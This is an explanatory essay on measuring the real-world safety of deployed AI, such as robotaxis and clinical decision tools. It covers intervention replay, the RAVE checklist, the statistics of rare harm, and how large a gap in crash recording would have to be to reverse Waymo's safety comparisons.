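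Hospitals can often start a silent trial quickly. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in Britain's National Health Service ran an AI on chest X-rays without showing radiologists its output. Because patients' care didn't change, managers could approve the test as a service evaluation. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Evidence from AI in actual use is scarcer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies of how clinical AI performs and is monitored after development, and only some covered AI that was already guiding care.

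### Replaying interventions

To count the errors that a human supervisor caught, a company has to log every intervention and estimate what would have happened without it, as Waymo did in its 2020 study.

The car first has to record its surroundings in the seconds before the takeover. Engineers then rerun the scene in a simulator with the software still in control. They can't know how other drivers would have reacted, so they run it many times with different reactions and note the share of runs that end in a crash. Adding up these shares for all takeovers gives the number of crashes the human probably prevented.

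Suppose a fleet has four crashes and 500 takeovers in a million supervised miles. If simulations of those takeovers without the human's intervention end in a crash 1.2% of the time on average, the human prevented about six crashes, and the software alone would have had about ten. If the engineers make the simulated drivers slightly slower to brake and the crash rate doubles to 2.4%, the total rises to 16. In both estimates, most of the crashes come from the simulator.

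Researchers can test the simulator by having it replay real crashes and near misses that weren't used to build it. If it predicts crashes in the near misses, its estimates are too high. The company usually owns both the simulator and the logs, so outsiders need access to both to repeat the test.

The human crash rate may need the same correction. A modern car can brake by itself when its driver fails to, so the crash rate for people in new cars leaves out some crashes that the car prevented. To learn how safe people are without this help, researchers would have to log the automatic braking and replay those scenes without it. This would raise the human crash rate and make the AI look better by comparison. If the question is whether robotaxis are safer than people in today's cars, the human crash rate should still reflect automatic braking.

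Interventions can also make things worse. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* found that clinical AI systems that received a correction often fixed the original error but added something potentially unsafe. A replay that assumes every intervention helped will therefore exaggerate what supervisors contribute.

Researchers cannot rerun a patient's treatment in a simulator, so they can only predict the harm that a prevented error would have done. For example, if a pharmacist stops a tenfold overdose, a panel of doctors can read the original order, without knowing that anyone changed it, and estimate the harm.

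Replay also misses precautions that prevent dangerous situations. If a supervisor turns off the automation two streets before a difficult junction, there is a log entry but no near-crash to simulate. Trained observers, like those on airline flights, can note some of these precautions, but someone has to judge what each precaution prevented.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) covers many of these choices in 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.) Seven of the 15 writers worked for companies that were developing self-driving vehicles, including four at Waymo. The others included Teoh and Kidd of IIHS and researchers from universities and insurers.

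The recommendations cover study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results. The items have different weights, and the table shows those that matter most for the faults discussed here.

| Fault | What the researchers should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal recording | Deal with differences in how the two sides report crashes | Required |
| Unlike conditions | Deal with differences in exposure, such as roads and hours | Recommended |
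| Mismatched units | Use the same units for both sides | Required |
| Hidden supervision | State whether a human operator or supervisor was present | Required |
| Remaining bias | Make reasonable choices that lean towards underestimating the AI's safety | Required |
| Dependence on one method | Show how the result changes under different choices | Recommended |
| Conclusions about rarer crashes | Account for causes that differ between minor and serious crashes | Required |

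Even the required items apply only where the data allow. The adjustment for exposure is only recommended, which seems too lenient because a difference in roads alone can create an apparent safety advantage. The working group may have been realistic, though, since few cities publish human mileage by street and hour.

The preference for conservative choices makes sense when a company wants to prove its cars are safer. But several conservative choices in the same study can hide a real benefit, which matters to a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars. Scanlon and colleagues also suggest reporting a range, such as a human crash rate with and without the correction for unreported crashes. A range is more useful than a single conservative figure because both the company and the city can use it.

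Researchers should also ask a narrow question. Scanlon and colleagues consider "Is a particular ADS [automated driving system] safer than human drivers?" too broad. They prefer to ask whether a particular driverless system has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area.

They recommend crashes per mile over miles per crash, the form Tesla uses, because equal gains in miles per crash can reflect very different reductions in crashes. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000, but by half if it is 250,000.

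The checklist is for cars without a human ready to take over, so it doesn't cover Tesla's supervised software. It also covers only driving, unlike the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose for any deployed AI.

### Cost, speed and rare harm

Rare harms are hard to measure with nearly all of these designs. If a harm doesn't occur in any of *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. A panel that reviewed 800 cases and found no severe errors could rule out only a rate above about 0.4%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews with no severe errors, which would cost about $375,000 at $12.50 each.

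| Design | Cost | Time | What it can show about rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded review | Moderate, rising with each case | Weeks | Little without tens of thousands of reviews |
| Capture–recapture | Low if both lists exist, though matching takes work | Weeks to months | Can estimate unrecorded deaths, if enough are in both lists |
| Random audit | Rises with the size of the audit | Weeks, or years if the illness develops slowly | Imprecise when misses are rare |
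| Differences in leniency | Low, because the records exist | Months | Nothing about cases that nobody let through |
| Randomised trial | High | Months to years | Strong evidence, but only with very large groups |
| Silent trial | Low to moderate | Months | Can find rare mistakes in many cases, but not the harm from using the AI |
| Replay | High at first, then low per case | Days once the simulator works | Can use near-crashes, but depends on the simulator |

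It makes sense to start with the designs that are cheap and can't hurt anyone. A hospital could run the AI silently for a few months, have a blinded panel grade a random sample of the AI's and the clinicians' decisions, and start a randomised trial only if the AI did well. Anchor-stream audits could then continue for as long as the AI is in use, because harms too rare for the trial to detect may appear among millions of patients.

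Researchers can make an audit more efficient by sampling more heavily where they expect mistakes. If most misses have AI scores just below the threshold, checking half of the cases in that range and 1% of the rest will find more misses than checking 5% of everything. Researchers must then weight the results so that each miss found among the rest counts as 100.

### How wrong the records would have to be

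Sometimes none of these studies exists and a decision can't wait. An analyst can then ask how unequal the recording would have to be to reverse the result. The AI is safer if the true ratio is below one, which by the observed-ratio formula means that

> observed ratio < AI recording probability / human recording probability

Waymo reported about 80 airbag crashes, compared with about 437 that human drivers would have had, a ratio of 0.18. Even if the police recorded every human airbag crash, Waymo's cars would be no safer than people only if the company's data included 18% or less of its airbag crashes, with at least 357 missing. If the police recorded only 80% of human airbag crashes, Waymo's data would have to include less than 15% of its own, with about 466 missing.

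The true ratio could be a little higher than the observed one, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of 80 goes up to about 100. That would raise the threshold from 18% to 23%. A company seems unlikely to leave three-quarters of its airbag crashes unreported, since other drivers, passengers and the police would know about many of them. Outsiders could check by counting how many of Waymo's airbag crashes in police records also appear in the federal data. This would be only a partial test, because a company might be more careful to report crashes that the police already know about.

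Smaller differences are much easier to reverse. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors in the first Penda study would disappear if reviewers had missed about one in six of the AI group's errors because its notes were better.

The same method works when the AI looks worse. In San Francisco, Waymo had 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles, about four times the national police-reported rate for human drivers. If Waymo reported all of its crashes, humans would have the higher crash rate if police knew about fewer than a quarter of human crashes. Two estimates of the share that police know about, for crashes with only property damage, are 40% and 16%, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The comparison can't show which is safer until someone measures the share of human crashes known to police more precisely.

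The calculation can include other faults as further factors. Suppose unequal recording, easier roads and help from supervisors each make an AI look 1.25 times safer than it is. Multiplied together, they make it look almost twice as safe as it is. An observed reduction of 82% would then correspond to a true reduction of about 65%, but an observed reduction of 40% would mean that the AI was 17% more dangerous than people.
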